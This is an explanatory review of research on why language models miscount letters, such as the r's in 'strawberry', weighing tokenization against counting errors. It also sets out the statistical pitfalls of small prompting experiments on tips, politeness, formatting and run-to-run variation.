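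Several causes can also operate together. Suppose a model recovers the right letters 80% of the time and, when it has them, counts correctly 75% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake never cancel out, it will answer correctly about 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75). Separating the letters would raise this to 75%. A tester could accurately describe that result as proof that tokens matter or as proof that counting is the larger problem.

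Repeated letters can help show why a model miscounts, because a pair can fall within one token or be split across two. If a model has learned that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two, a pair of r's within one token should be harder to count than a split pair. If the model has trouble adding up counts from different tokens, the split pair should be harder. If it is simply bad at counting past one, the two should be about equally hard.

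The number of letters per token is not a clean test of whether tokens cause miscounting. Longer tokens hide more letters, but they exist because their strings are common, and common words are more likely to be spelled out in the training text. The two effects could cancel. If the difficulty is adding across tokens, as in one version of the counting explanation, words with fewer and longer tokens should produce fewer errors.

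A model that reads characters avoids the problem of hidden letters, but it takes more computation to run. According to the LessWrong post, the average token is about four characters long, so the same text would take up about four times as many positions in the model's input. For a fair comparison, the character model and the token model must be the same size and trained on the same text, because a character model that counts badly might only be a weaker model.

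Asking a model to count items it receives separately, such as the words in a list, tests its counting without involving spelling. A row of dots is a poor choice because tokenizers merge runs of dots, just as they merge common strings of letters.

"Strawberry" is now a bad word for any of these tests, because the text that models learn from includes discussion of the question. A model can give the right answer from memory, without recovering or counting the letters. In Language Log's *AI counting again*, one version of Google's Gemini 2.0 still reported two r's and another reported three, but the correct answer alone doesn't show whether the second version counted them.

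## What do the tests say about tokens and letter counting?

To test the token theory, researchers asked models about thousands of words, most of them less famous than "strawberry". Four teams tested GPT-4o, one of the models users had caught miscounting in 2024. Fu and colleagues asked for the count of each letter in 10,000 words, and Xu and Ma asked about one letter in each of 500 words. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked for the number of r's in 7,790 words. In *CharBench*, the largest test, Uzan and Pinter (2025) drew their questions from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters.

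| Test | What GPT-4o had to count | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Every letter in the word | 83% |
| Xu and Ma | One letter that occurs in the word | 82% |
| Conde and colleagues | The r's in the word | 85% |
| Uzan and Pinter | One letter | 89% |

The mistake was real and wasn't limited to one word. Smaller models did much worse. Four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters miscounted at least one letter in 63% to 74% of the words that Fu and colleagues used.

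The scores can make the models look better than they were. Xu and Ma picked each letter from the word itself, so the right answer was never 0 and averaged only 1.22. A program that always answered "1" would have scored at least about 77%. GPT-4o barely beat that, and the other eight models scored between 27% and 61%. Few of the questions asked about a letter that occurs three times, as "r" does in "strawberry".

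### Letters that occur more than once

The eight models that Fu and colleagues tested had much higher error rates on letters that occur more than once in a word. To measure repetition, they subtracted the number of different letters in a word from its total number of letters. "Strawberry" has 10 letters, 8 of them different, so it scores 2. The rank correlation between this score and errors ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, the highest for any property they examined.

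Uzan and Pinter found similar results with other words and a different prompt. GPT-4o was less likely to answer correctly when the true count was higher. This correlation was −0.34, stronger than the correlation with word length or any property of the tokens. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a correlation close to zero.

The models that Fu and colleagues tested rarely reported letters that weren't in the word, a sign that tokens don't hide the letters completely. For letters that occur exactly twice in a word, the team also compared pairs inside one token, like the r's in "berry", with pairs split across two tokens. The error rates were similar, which suggests that the models were bad at counting past one, wherever the letters were.

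When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low. That fits poor counting, but also a habit of giving common answers.

The prompt may have made the letters easier to recognise than they are in a normal conversation, though. Fu and colleagues asked for a list of all the letters with their counts, so the model had to write down each letter before counting it, which it doesn't have to do when a user asks only for the number of r's. The prompt also included "strawberry" as a worked example, which listed three r's but, as printed in the paper, left out the t. A model that followed the example too closely could have left out letters from other words.

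### Rare words, split words and long tokens

The token theory suggests that models should do worse on rare words, because the training text contains fewer clues to their spelling. Fu and colleagues found no such effect; the correlation between errors and word frequency was between −0.05 and 0.02. They couldn't inspect the models' training text, so they used word frequencies from a public collection of text containing a trillion words.

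Words made of common tokens had slightly fewer errors. All eight correlations between token frequency and errors were negative, ranging from −0.08 to −0.15. Fu and colleagues count this as no effect, but with 10,000 words the standard error is only about 0.01. The reason may be spelling, or that words made of common tokens are shorter.

The number of tokens in a word mattered little. In Fu and colleagues' study, its correlation with errors was between 0.14 and 0.30, compared with 0.40 to 0.59 for the number of letters. Longer words usually have more tokens, so length probably explains some of the correlation between tokens and errors. In Uzan and Pinter's counting test, the correlation between the number of tokens and a correct answer was 0.01 for GPT-4o and −0.05 on average across seven models.

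Tokens mattered more when models had to locate a letter than when they had to count it. Uzan and Pinter asked for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence, such as the first e in "cheese". The models averaged 44% on first occurrences and 32% on last ones, compared with 77% on counting. GPT-4o did worse when the letter was in a longer token, with correlations of about −0.25, the strongest for any property they examined on these tasks. A model can count an r if it knows that a token contains one, but to locate the r it also needs to know the order of the letters. The pattern was less consistent in the weaker models, some of which were more affected by how far into the word the letter was.

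### Putting each letter in its own token

The strongest evidence for the token theory comes from changing how text is split into tokens. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's and b's in random strings, each written in four ways. With nothing between the letters, the tokenizer merged them into chunks of about two to four letters. Spaces or commas kept the letters apart, but a letter could still share a token with the space next to it. Adding quotation marks around each letter gave every letter its own token.

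The model either answered directly or followed instructions to write down a running count. Each figure in the table is the share of correct answers for 1,000 strings, when the model counted the a's:

| How the letters appeared | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between them | 30% | 46% | 6% | 2% |
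| Spaces | 46% | 58% | 8% | 11% |
| Commas and spaces | 56% | 55% | 10% | 28% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 51% | 97% | 8% | 56% |

For the shorter strings, fully separating the letters raised the accuracy of direct answers by 21 points, and a running count alone raised accuracy by 16. Using both raised it by 67 points, much more than the two separate gains combined. A running count helps only if the model can identify what to add at each step, and separate letters help less if the model has to produce the total at once. For the longer strings, direct answers were nearly always wrong even when every letter had its own token, so the token theory can't explain those errors.

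The errors also changed. In the longer strings, when the letters were merged into tokens, every wrong count was too low, as would happen if the model missed some of the letters inside the tokens. When the letters were separate, most wrong counts were off by one to three.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team tested only with a running count, started from a higher score. For strings of 30 to 40 letters, its score for counting a's rose from 51% with merged letters to 87% with fully separate ones and 91% with plain commas. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fully separate format did slightly worse than commas because its extra quotation marks made the written count too long for the model.

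They also found that rare letters were easier to count. In strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e, GPT-4o mini got 62% of the z's right and 52% of the e's when each letter had its own token. Fu and colleagues also found more errors for common letters and attributed this to common letters repeating more often within a word. That can't be the whole explanation, because each letter was equally likely to occur in these strings.

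### Why the conclusions differ

Zhang and colleagues concluded that tokens greatly affect counting, while Fu and colleagues concluded that they aren't the main problem. Both can be right, because a correlation between errors and a word's tokens can't show what would happen if the model received letters instead.

Fu and colleagues and Uzan and Pinter compared words that had all gone through a tokenizer, so they could find out which words were harder than others, but not how much harder tokenization makes all of them. As an invented example, suppose a model counts letters correctly 80% of the time whether a word is one, two or three tokens long, and 95% of the time when it receives the word as single letters. Accuracy would have no correlation with the number of tokens, even though tokenization lowered it by 15 percentage points.

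Xu and Ma tested the token theory by changing the tokens. They put dashes, spaces or commas between a word's letters, and in a separate test they made the software pass the word to the model as single letters, without adding any characters. The models did about as well as before, or worse, and Xu and Ma concluded that the theory was wrong.

Their experiment differs from that of Zhang and colleagues in several ways that could explain the opposite result:

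- Xu and Ma used real words. A model may have learned from its training text how "berry" is spelled, but it is unlikely to have met the spelling of a chunk like "abaa". Separating the letters gives it little new information about the word and a great deal about the random string.
- The right answer was usually 1, whereas a string of 10 to 20 random a's and b's contains about seven or eight of each.
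- The models didn't have to write a running count, and separate letters helped most when they did.
- Most of the models were small, and all but GPT-4o scored lower than a program that always answers "1". Hidden letters can't have been their only problem.

Xu and Ma also noted that none of the changes using dashes, spaces or commas helped every model. That is a strict standard, because a change that helped some models and hurt others would have failed it.

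Uzan and Pinter object to separators in general because they make the input longer and less like the text the model learned from. The result may therefore reflect the strange format as well as the new tokens. This is a good reason to doubt a test in which separators made no difference, since the format could have cancelled a real benefit. It is a weaker objection to the test by Zhang and colleagues, whose model improved by up to 80 points despite the format.

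Wording alone can also change the score. When Xu and Ma asked their letter question in five other ways, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82% to between 85% and 93%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 35% on the original question and between 22% and 55% on the others. Because no version helped consistently, Xu and Ma concluded that phrasing didn't cause the errors. But differences this large could easily hide a moderate effect of tokens.

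Together, the experiments suggest that tokens hinder letter counting most when a model hasn't learned their spelling. A capable model seems to have learned most of the letters in ordinary words and to make mistakes mainly when a letter repeats.

### Giving a model the spelling

Rabe and colleagues tested the effect of tokens hiding spelling, without adding separators. They trained two models of about 900 million parameters on the same tokens in the same order, but built each token's spelling into one model's vectors. On 2,450 letter-counting questions, the model with spelling got 27.4% right and the ordinary model got 12.6%.

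This is good evidence that missing spelling information can cause errors, at least in a small model that has had little text to learn spellings from. It also shows that supplying the spelling isn't enough, since neither model spelled a word backwards in 100 attempts and both usually wrote it forwards.

Rabe and colleagues also trained a model in which every token was given some other token's spelling. It still predicted ordinary text slightly better than the plain model, so part of the general benefit didn't come from correct spelling. However, they don't report how well that model counted letters, so the letter-counting result lacks a placebo test.

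### Training a model to count

A model can also learn from practice. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of 7,790 words, giving it the number of r's in each, and tested it on another set of the same size. They did the same for a's and m's:

| Model | Errors on r | Errors on a | Errors on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Trained on r | 0.7% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained on a | 8.4% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
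| Trained on m | 5.3% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. That could explain the fall from 15.3% to 0.7%, but not why the same training also removed most of the errors on m, because examples about r's can't teach a model which tokens contain an m. The model probably knew most of those spellings already and learned to use them better.

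A simpler explanation for the gain might be that practice with r's taught the model that the answer is often 0. Many words contain no m, so this would lower the errors if the original model often reported an m that wasn't there. The study doesn't break the errors down by the true count, so we can't tell whether it did. Neither explanation makes clear why errors in counting a's hardly changed unless the training was about a's.

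Xu and Ma had less success with Llama 3. They trained it on 10,000 examples of their letter question, with written reasoning, and its score rose from 35% to 70%. A program that always answers "1" would still score higher. The training also lowered the model's accuracy at counting the different letters in a word, from 58% to 35%, and at counting all the letters, from 75% to 64%.

### Counting the words in a list

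Counting the words in a list involves no spelling. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly released models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common English words, others rare words, foreign words or random strings of consonants and digits.

On lists of common words, the models gave the right number between 30% and 86% of the time, so they were unreliable at counting even when nothing was hidden. The mistakes varied by model. Qwen 2.5 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right every time for lists of 10 common words but only 5% of the time for lists of 11, which it tended to count as 12. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was nearly always too low. A preference for certain numbers explains these mistakes better than a general inability to count.

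The random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. This rules out the idea that more tokens always make counting harder. The strings were easier to tell apart than ordinary words, which may have offset some harm from the extra tokens.

The result is only indirect evidence about "strawberry". When a model counts letters, a token that contains several letters hides the things it has to count. When it counts items in a list, the tokenizer may split an item into pieces, but the spaces still show where each item begins and ends, and the model doesn't need to know how the item is spelled. Ait Hou and colleagues treat letter counting as a different task and don't claim to have refuted the token theory for it.

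### Is the right count somewhere inside the model?

Ait Hou and colleagues also used probes, which are simple formulas for predicting something from a model's internal numbers. When a model gave the wrong length for a list, the probe still predicted the right one 85% to 96% of the time. A probe fitted to shuffled answers was right about 7% of the time. The models seem to have computed the right length and then written a different number.

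However, a probe shows only that researchers can read the count, not that the model uses it. Adjusting the model's calculations to correct its answers had mixed results. In Qwen 2.5 32B, one adjustment fixed 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

Letter counting may go wrong in a similar way. According to Ait Hou and colleagues' summary, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models represent the correct letter count in their early and middle layers and suppress it in later ones. If so, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that tokenisation prevented the model from accessing the letters.

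Probes for letter counts need careful checks because the count may be easy to guess from other information. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares probes in 16 models with guesses based only on simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. In the original counting task, these guesses were right 68% of the time, and the probes did better in only 2 models. In a redesigned task, where the guesses were right 40% of the time, the probes did better in 14. For the simpler question of whether a word contains a given letter, the probes did better in all 16. Most of the models therefore seem to carry some information about the count, but a high probe score on the original task would have been poor evidence for it.

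### Writing out the steps

The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason step by step in writing before it answers. Xu and Ma compared several ways of doing this with direct answers, and all of them helped. GPT-4o got close to 100%. In one example, Llama 3 said "confusable" has two a's when it had to answer immediately, but when it reasoned first, it spelled the word with hyphens and found one.

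Spelling a word out separates its letters and also makes them easier to count. Tests with lists help distinguish these two effects. Ait Hou and colleagues had three models write out the items of a list before giving the total, and accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. The items were already separate, so writing them out must have helped with the counting itself.

Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee a good result. A version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got only 45% of the lists of common words right when told to answer with just a number.

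A model can avoid the problem by writing code to count the letters. When Xu and Ma asked models specialised in programming to do this in Python, the code counted perfectly, although the same models made mistakes when they answered in words. A chatbot that can run code may give the right number without being any better at counting.

### Newer chatbots and the famous question

By late 2025, according to Rabe and colleagues, the most advanced models answered the "strawberry" question correctly when asked directly, but small changes could still mislead them. The team's screenshots from 16 November 2025 show ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on variants of the question. Gemini failed on a version with an extra r in "strawberry" and an added parenthesis. Other variants used misspelled or made-up words.

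Rabe and colleagues say that such failures were not hard to find, but that they chose the examples from a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail. The screenshots prove that the weakness still existed, but they don't show how common it was. The GPT-4o scores don't show that either, because they come from an older model.

A model that has memorised the answer would likely get the original question right and close variants wrong. Rabe and colleagues also present screenshots from 7 January 2026 as evidence that developers explicitly trained recent models on the question. That is plausible, since the question had become a public embarrassment. But a chatbot's replies can't show whether a company deliberately added the question to the training data or the model picked up the answer from the many web pages that discuss it.

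The variants don't settle whether the model has memorised the answer, either. If someone adds a fourth r to "strawberry", a model might answer "three" because it remembers the famous word, but it might also answer wrongly because the misspelling consists of unfamiliar tokens, as the token theory predicts, or because it counts badly when a letter occurs four times. A better test would use correctly spelled words of similar length that also contain some letter three times, with as many trials for each word as for "strawberry". A model that had only memorised the famous answer would do much worse on the other words, while one that had learned to count letters in general, as GPT-4o partly did when Conde and colleagues trained it, would do about equally well on all of them.

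## Why do small prompting experiments mislead?

Anyone can run a prompting experiment by sending a request, sending it again with a sentence about a tip added, and comparing the answers. A test this small can show an effect that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or get the size of a real one badly wrong. The likelihood of each mistake depends on a few numbers, most of which a tester can work out before sending the first request.

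### Too few answers

Vogel averaged five completions for each version of her prompt and found that a $200 tip made the answers 11% longer. Whether five are enough depends on how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, which her published averages don't show. In Lynch's December test, the standard deviation of the answers was about 15% of their average length. This is a rough substitute that may not apply to Vogel's prompt, because Lynch used a different request, though both asked for machine-learning code.

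If Vogel's answers varied as much as Lynch's, with a standard deviation of 15%, the standard error of the gap between two averages of five would be 15% × √(2/5), or about 9.5%. The 11% gap would then be only 1.2 standard errors, and about one experiment in four would show a gap at least that large even if the tip had no effect. Her result would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of her answers was below about 9%.

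A tester can also work backwards from the effect to the number of answers. Call the standard deviation *s*, the true gap *d* and the number of completions for each condition *n*. The standard error of the gap is *s* × √(2/*n*), and a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, so for 80% of them to pass that limit, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The true gap therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives:

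*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (*s*/*d*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)²

Here is what the formula gives for the three effects in Vogel's test, with the borrowed scatter of 15%:

| Version of the prompt | Change in length | Completions needed for each condition | Power with five completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 tip | 11% longer | About 30 | 21% |
| $20 tip | 6% longer | About 98 | 10% |
| Refusal to tip | 2% shorter | About 882 | 6% |

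Small tests also exaggerate effects. With five completions per condition, a difference in answer length has to reach about 19% to be significant. If a tip's true effect is to lengthen answers by 6%, every significant result will overstate it at least threefold. If the true effect is 2%, about one significant result in four will point in the wrong direction.

The order of Vogel's results is more impressive than any one of the gaps. Answers got longer as the offer rose, and if money made no difference, the four averages would fall in that order only one time in 24. But people would have found other orders convincing too. If the refusal had also lengthened the answer, someone could have said that any mention of money helps.

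### The best of many attempts

A p-value below 0.05 should be rare when there is no effect, but anyone who runs enough tests will probably get one. With 18 independent tests of useless incentives, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

The number 18 comes from the programmer who tried nine promises and nine threats when asking GPT-3.5 for stories of exactly 200 characters. These tests weren't independent, because the programmer compared every set of stories with the same 100 plain ones. Sharing a comparison group lowers the chance of at least one false positive to roughly 40%, but false positives tend to occur together. If the plain stories happen to be unusually bad, many incentives will look good at once.

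The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the limit by the number of tests. For 18 tests, the p-value must be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. Under this stricter limit, detecting an 11% effect with 80% power requires about 55 completions per condition instead of 30.

Picking the best of many prompts also tends to exaggerate how well it works. Suppose somebody tries 100 useless combinations of promises and threats, as many as the programmer tried, with 30 answers for each and the same scatter of 15%. Each average then has a standard error of 2.7%. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best combination will look about 7% better than it is, and the worst about 7% worse. If some combinations do work, the winner will probably be both good and lucky, and its score will drop when somebody tests it again.

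The programmer sensibly generated 200 stories for each of the six leading combinations. In the invented example, if all six were useless, the best would now look only about 1.3% better than it is.

A correction for multiple testing works only if it counts every test. Somebody who offers a chatbot $20, then $200, then pleads that their job depends on the answer has run three tests. If they post only the one that worked, readers will judge it as though it were the only one.

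### Ten runs of the same 50 questions

Asking a chatbot the same few questions repeatedly doesn't make up for having too few questions. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o is more accurate when the user is rude. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions, each in five tones. The very polite versions opened with phrases like "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with insults like "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered all 50 questions ten times in each tone. It averaged 80.8% correct when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, and the paper gives the p-value for this difference as 0.0.

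A 4-point difference on 50 questions is two questions. The p-value is so small because Dobariya and Kumar compared ten scores for each tone, and the scores hardly varied: GPT-4o got 40 or 41 questions right in the very polite runs and 41 to 43 in the very rude ones. That is good evidence that the same model would show a similar gap on the same 50 questions in the same words, but it is no evidence about other questions. Similarly, weighing one man and one woman ten times each would measure their weights very precisely but wouldn't show whether men are heavier than women.

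To find out whether rudeness helps in general, a tester has to treat the questions as the sample. If two answers changed from wrong to right and none changed back, the p-value would be 0.5, the chance that two tossed coins land the same way up. Even if none got worse, at least six of the 50 answers would have to improve for the result to be significant, a gain of 12 points. An error in the answer key could also matter when the difference is only two questions, and the researchers had used ChatGPT to write both the questions and the key.

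They later ran a larger study. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, again, used what appear to be the same 50 questions and added 570 from MMLU, the general-knowledge test. They also tested three more models. These are the results for GPT-4o and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

| Model and test | Questions | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 50 | 80.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
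| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 50 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 570 | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50 | 90% | 84% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, MMLU | 570 | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% |

In the retest, GPT-4o's gain from rudeness over politeness shrank from 4 points to 0.4 on the 50 questions and 0.2 on the 570. Neutral prompts had ranked third of five in 2025 but now ranked last on the 50 questions. The new difference between very rude and neutral prompts again had a small p-value, 0.011, although it amounts to about one question.

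Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows the problem even more clearly. With very rude prompts, it scored 8 percentage points higher than with neutral ones on the 50-question set, but 4 points lower on the 570-question set. This model gave the same answers in every run, so repeating the small test would not have exposed the problem. Dobariya and Kumar therefore compared the tones question by question on the larger set, and the loss of about 22 questions was still statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

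They also split the 570 questions into 57 subjects of ten and looked for effects of tone on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the subjects most sensitive to tone, the best and worst tones were 18 to 23 percentage points apart, or about two questions out of ten. They acknowledge that ten questions per subject are too few to generalise from.

A single run is even riskier when answers vary between runs. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times, with the questions always worded in the same very polite tone. Its score ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%, or from 500 to 512 correct answers. A tester who ran two tones once each could easily find a gap of a percentage point or more that tone did not cause.

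### What larger studies of politeness found

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) had already found the opposite of the 50-question result, using 5,700 questions from MMLU. GPT-3.5 got 60.0% right with the politest prompt and 51.9% with the rudest, a difference of about 460 questions, which is far too many to be chance. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, while GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the rudest prompt.

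This study has a different weakness, because it used thousands of questions but only eight prompts, one for each level of politeness. Dobariya and Kumar point out that the rudest prompt called the model a "scumbag". Without that prompt, GPT-3.5's scores ranged only from 57.1% to 60.0% and Llama's from 49.0% to 55.3%, and neither rose steadily with politeness. The study is strong evidence that this prompt lowered two of the models' scores, but much weaker evidence that rudeness in general did, because eight prompts can't represent all prompts, just as 50 questions can't represent all questions.

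In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the polite and rude openings from the 50-question study on 1,446 questions. They ran each question ten times, averaged the runs, and calculated the uncertainty across questions. Three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones gave 54 comparisons, of which four were significant. Chance alone would produce about 2.7 significant results on average and, if the comparisons were independent, four or more about 28% of the time.

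But counting significant results can understate a small, consistent effect. In the 36 comparisons that involved very rude prompts, the models did worse with the rude version in 27 and better in only 5. The comparisons overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be. But in the comparisons with neutral prompts alone, the models still did worse with the rude version in 12 and better in 2, with four ties. Cai and colleagues write that the effects faded when they combined the subjects, yet three of those 18 combined comparisons were significant, a larger share than when the subjects were separate. The rude openings may well have lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout by a point or two.

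Some models react much more strongly. In Dobariya and Kumar's larger study, GPT-5 nano scored 82.4% with neutral prompts and 71.2% with threats, or about 63 fewer correct answers out of 570. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with threats. In *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara collected 22,500 prompt-response pairs in three languages and also concluded that the effect of politeness depends on the language and the model. Even a real effect in one chatbot is therefore a poor basis for advice about chatbots in general.

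### Punctuation can change the score

Adding "I'll tip you $200" to a prompt makes an offer, but it also changes the text, which could affect a model's response apart from what the words mean. Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) by changing formatting that has no bearing on the task. Their prompts labelled each part, for example with "Passage:" and "Answer:", and they varied the capitals, the spacing and the punctuation between parts while keeping the words the same.

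For one task, Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between two prompt formats. GPT-3.5 was less sensitive, but across 53 tasks the typical gap between its best and worst formats was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56. Researchers searched 320 formats to find these gaps, so two formats picked at random would usually give much closer results. But even with only 10 formats per task, the median gap across the models was 7.5 points.

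No format was good for every model, so changing the format can reverse a comparison. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, a second format reversed the result by at least as much 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Two careful testers, each with 1,000 test questions and a small p-value, could therefore publish opposite conclusions about the same models because they used different separators. Similarly, a tip that helps in one format could do nothing in another.

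Later work found that rewording prompts also caused large gaps in scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B were 45 points apart, and another, with 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On a science test, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's scores across templates was 28 points when they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. It fell to half a point when a second model read the written answers and judged whether they meant the same as the correct one. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared probabilities too, so the same objection applies to their work. In Chen and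 colleagues' study of GPT-4, the automatic judge similarly marked working code as wrong because of the formatting around it.

But Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions, and the results leave some sensitivity to wording unexplained. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The verdict varied for the other 27%, and for 48% of GPQA's science questions. Any single rewording would affect fewer questions, because these figures count a change under any of the 12 templates.

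### Gains and losses that cancel

An average can hide these changes almost completely. Suppose adding a promise of money changes 7 answers out of 100, four from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. The score rises by only one point. If 100,000 people each try the promise on one of the questions, about 4,000 will see a wrong answer become right, and about 3,000 will see the reverse.

The sentence did change the answer for the 4,000, and if the software always picks the most likely token, they can repeat the demonstration as often as they like. But they are wrong to think that the sentence would do the same for other questions, or that the money was the reason. An irrelevant sentence might have flipped just as many answers, though probably different ones.

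In the date experiments, for example, changing the date flipped on average 20.5% of SmolLM3's answers to a set of programming problems, while the score changed by only 3.5 points. Zahran and colleagues also found that the text of the answers differed between two dates in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Someone who changes a prompt and looks for a difference will therefore often find one.

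People also tend to try a trick after a bad answer, which makes the trick look more effective than it is. Suppose a model with some randomness in its answers gets a question right 60% of the time, and everyone who got a wrong answer asks again and offers the model a tip. If the tip has no effect, about 60% of them will still get a right answer, just as they would have by asking again without it, but the tip will seem to have fixed most of the failures.

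### Differences that no one intended

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the sampling but not every source of variation. In 2025 work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues traced some of the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

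To save time, the software usually processes several requests together in a batch. With a commercial chatbot, the size of the batch can depend on how many other people are using it at that moment. Batch size and the type of processor can both change how the computer does its arithmetic. The differences are normally far too small to notice, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the chatbot picks.

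To compare these effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave MMLU to Llama 3.1 8B under different conditions:

| What they changed | Settings tried | Standard deviation, relative to average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% |
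| Type of processor | 3 | 0.48% |

All of these are about half a percentage point or less. The paper concludes that the date matters more than the batch, the precision or the processor. But three settings give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the order at the bottom of the table means little. Variation this small won't produce a 10-point effect on a large test, but it can change the answer to a single question, which is all that a comparison of two screenshots tests.

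Commercial models don't always vary in this way. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 twice on each of seven days with the temperature at 0, its two scores on each test were identical every day. Such stability can also mislead testers. A tester who repeats one prompt 100 times at temperature 0 and gets 100 identical answers has only one observation, and can't use the standard error of zero to draw conclusions about other prompts.

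Unannounced changes to a chatbot can have large effects on the results. Anthropic imposed a word limit on Claude Code for four days in April 2026. Someone who tested prompts without tips the week before, then prompts with tips during those four days, could have concluded that offering money makes Claude terse. Dobariya and Kumar didn't specify which snapshot of GPT-4o they used in their first paper, so a change in the model may partly explain why the benefit of rudeness had shrunk by 2026.

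Professional tests often leave conditions unspecified as well. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used programs and leaderboards for testing models, and none fixed the date in the system prompt by default. They also checked 16 published papers on models that receive the current date automatically. Thirteen papers named the processor and ten gave the temperature or an equivalent setting, but none gave the date.

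### Why false positives spread

All these faults would do less damage if people reported every test. Suppose 1,000 people each test a sentence that has no effect on answer length, generating five completions with it and five without. About 25 will get significantly longer answers with the sentence, by 19% or more if lengths vary as much as in Lynch's data. About another 25 will get significantly shorter answers, and the other 950 will find no significant difference. If only the first 25 post their results, readers will see 25 independent confirmations that the sentence makes answers longer.

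Small tests miss more real effects, so a larger share of their positive results are false. Suppose people test 100 tricks, of which 10 make answers 11% longer and 90 do nothing. With five completions per condition, only about two of the 10 working tricks will show a significant gain, and so will about two of the useless ones, so about half of the apparent successes are false. With 30 completions per condition, about eight of the working tricks will show a significant gain, along with about two useless ones, so only about a fifth of the apparent successes are false.

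Nobody knows how many people promised ChatGPT a tip in December 2023, saw no difference and didn't report it. Reporters can't correct for tests they never hear about, and they sometimes leave out tests they could have found, as Semafor did with the failed attempt to repeat Lynch's test.

Surprising results make the problem worse. A finding that rudeness helps is interesting because people expected the opposite, with some support from earlier research. It therefore needs stronger evidence than an unsurprising result, but people will share it without that evidence.

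### When a failed replication proves little

People who know about these faults can make the opposite mistake and treat a small test that finds nothing as a refutation. If someone repeated Vogel's test with five completions for each condition, and a $200 tip did make answers 11% longer, the test would miss the effect about 79% of the time. If the tip had no effect, the test would find nothing 95% of the time. A null result is only 1.2 times as likely if Vogel was wrong as if she was right, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The first attempt to repeat Lynch's test was larger, but it was also weak evidence against him.

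The confidence interval shows whether a test that finds no effect is good evidence that there is none. If the repeat of Vogel's test gave two equal averages, the 95% interval would run from about −19% to +19%, which includes her 11%. Cai and colleagues also found no significant difference between neutral and very rude prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash on humanities questions, but their interval ran only from a gain of 1.7 points with rudeness to a loss of 0.8. This makes an effect as large as the 4 points from the 50-question study very unlikely for that model and those questions.

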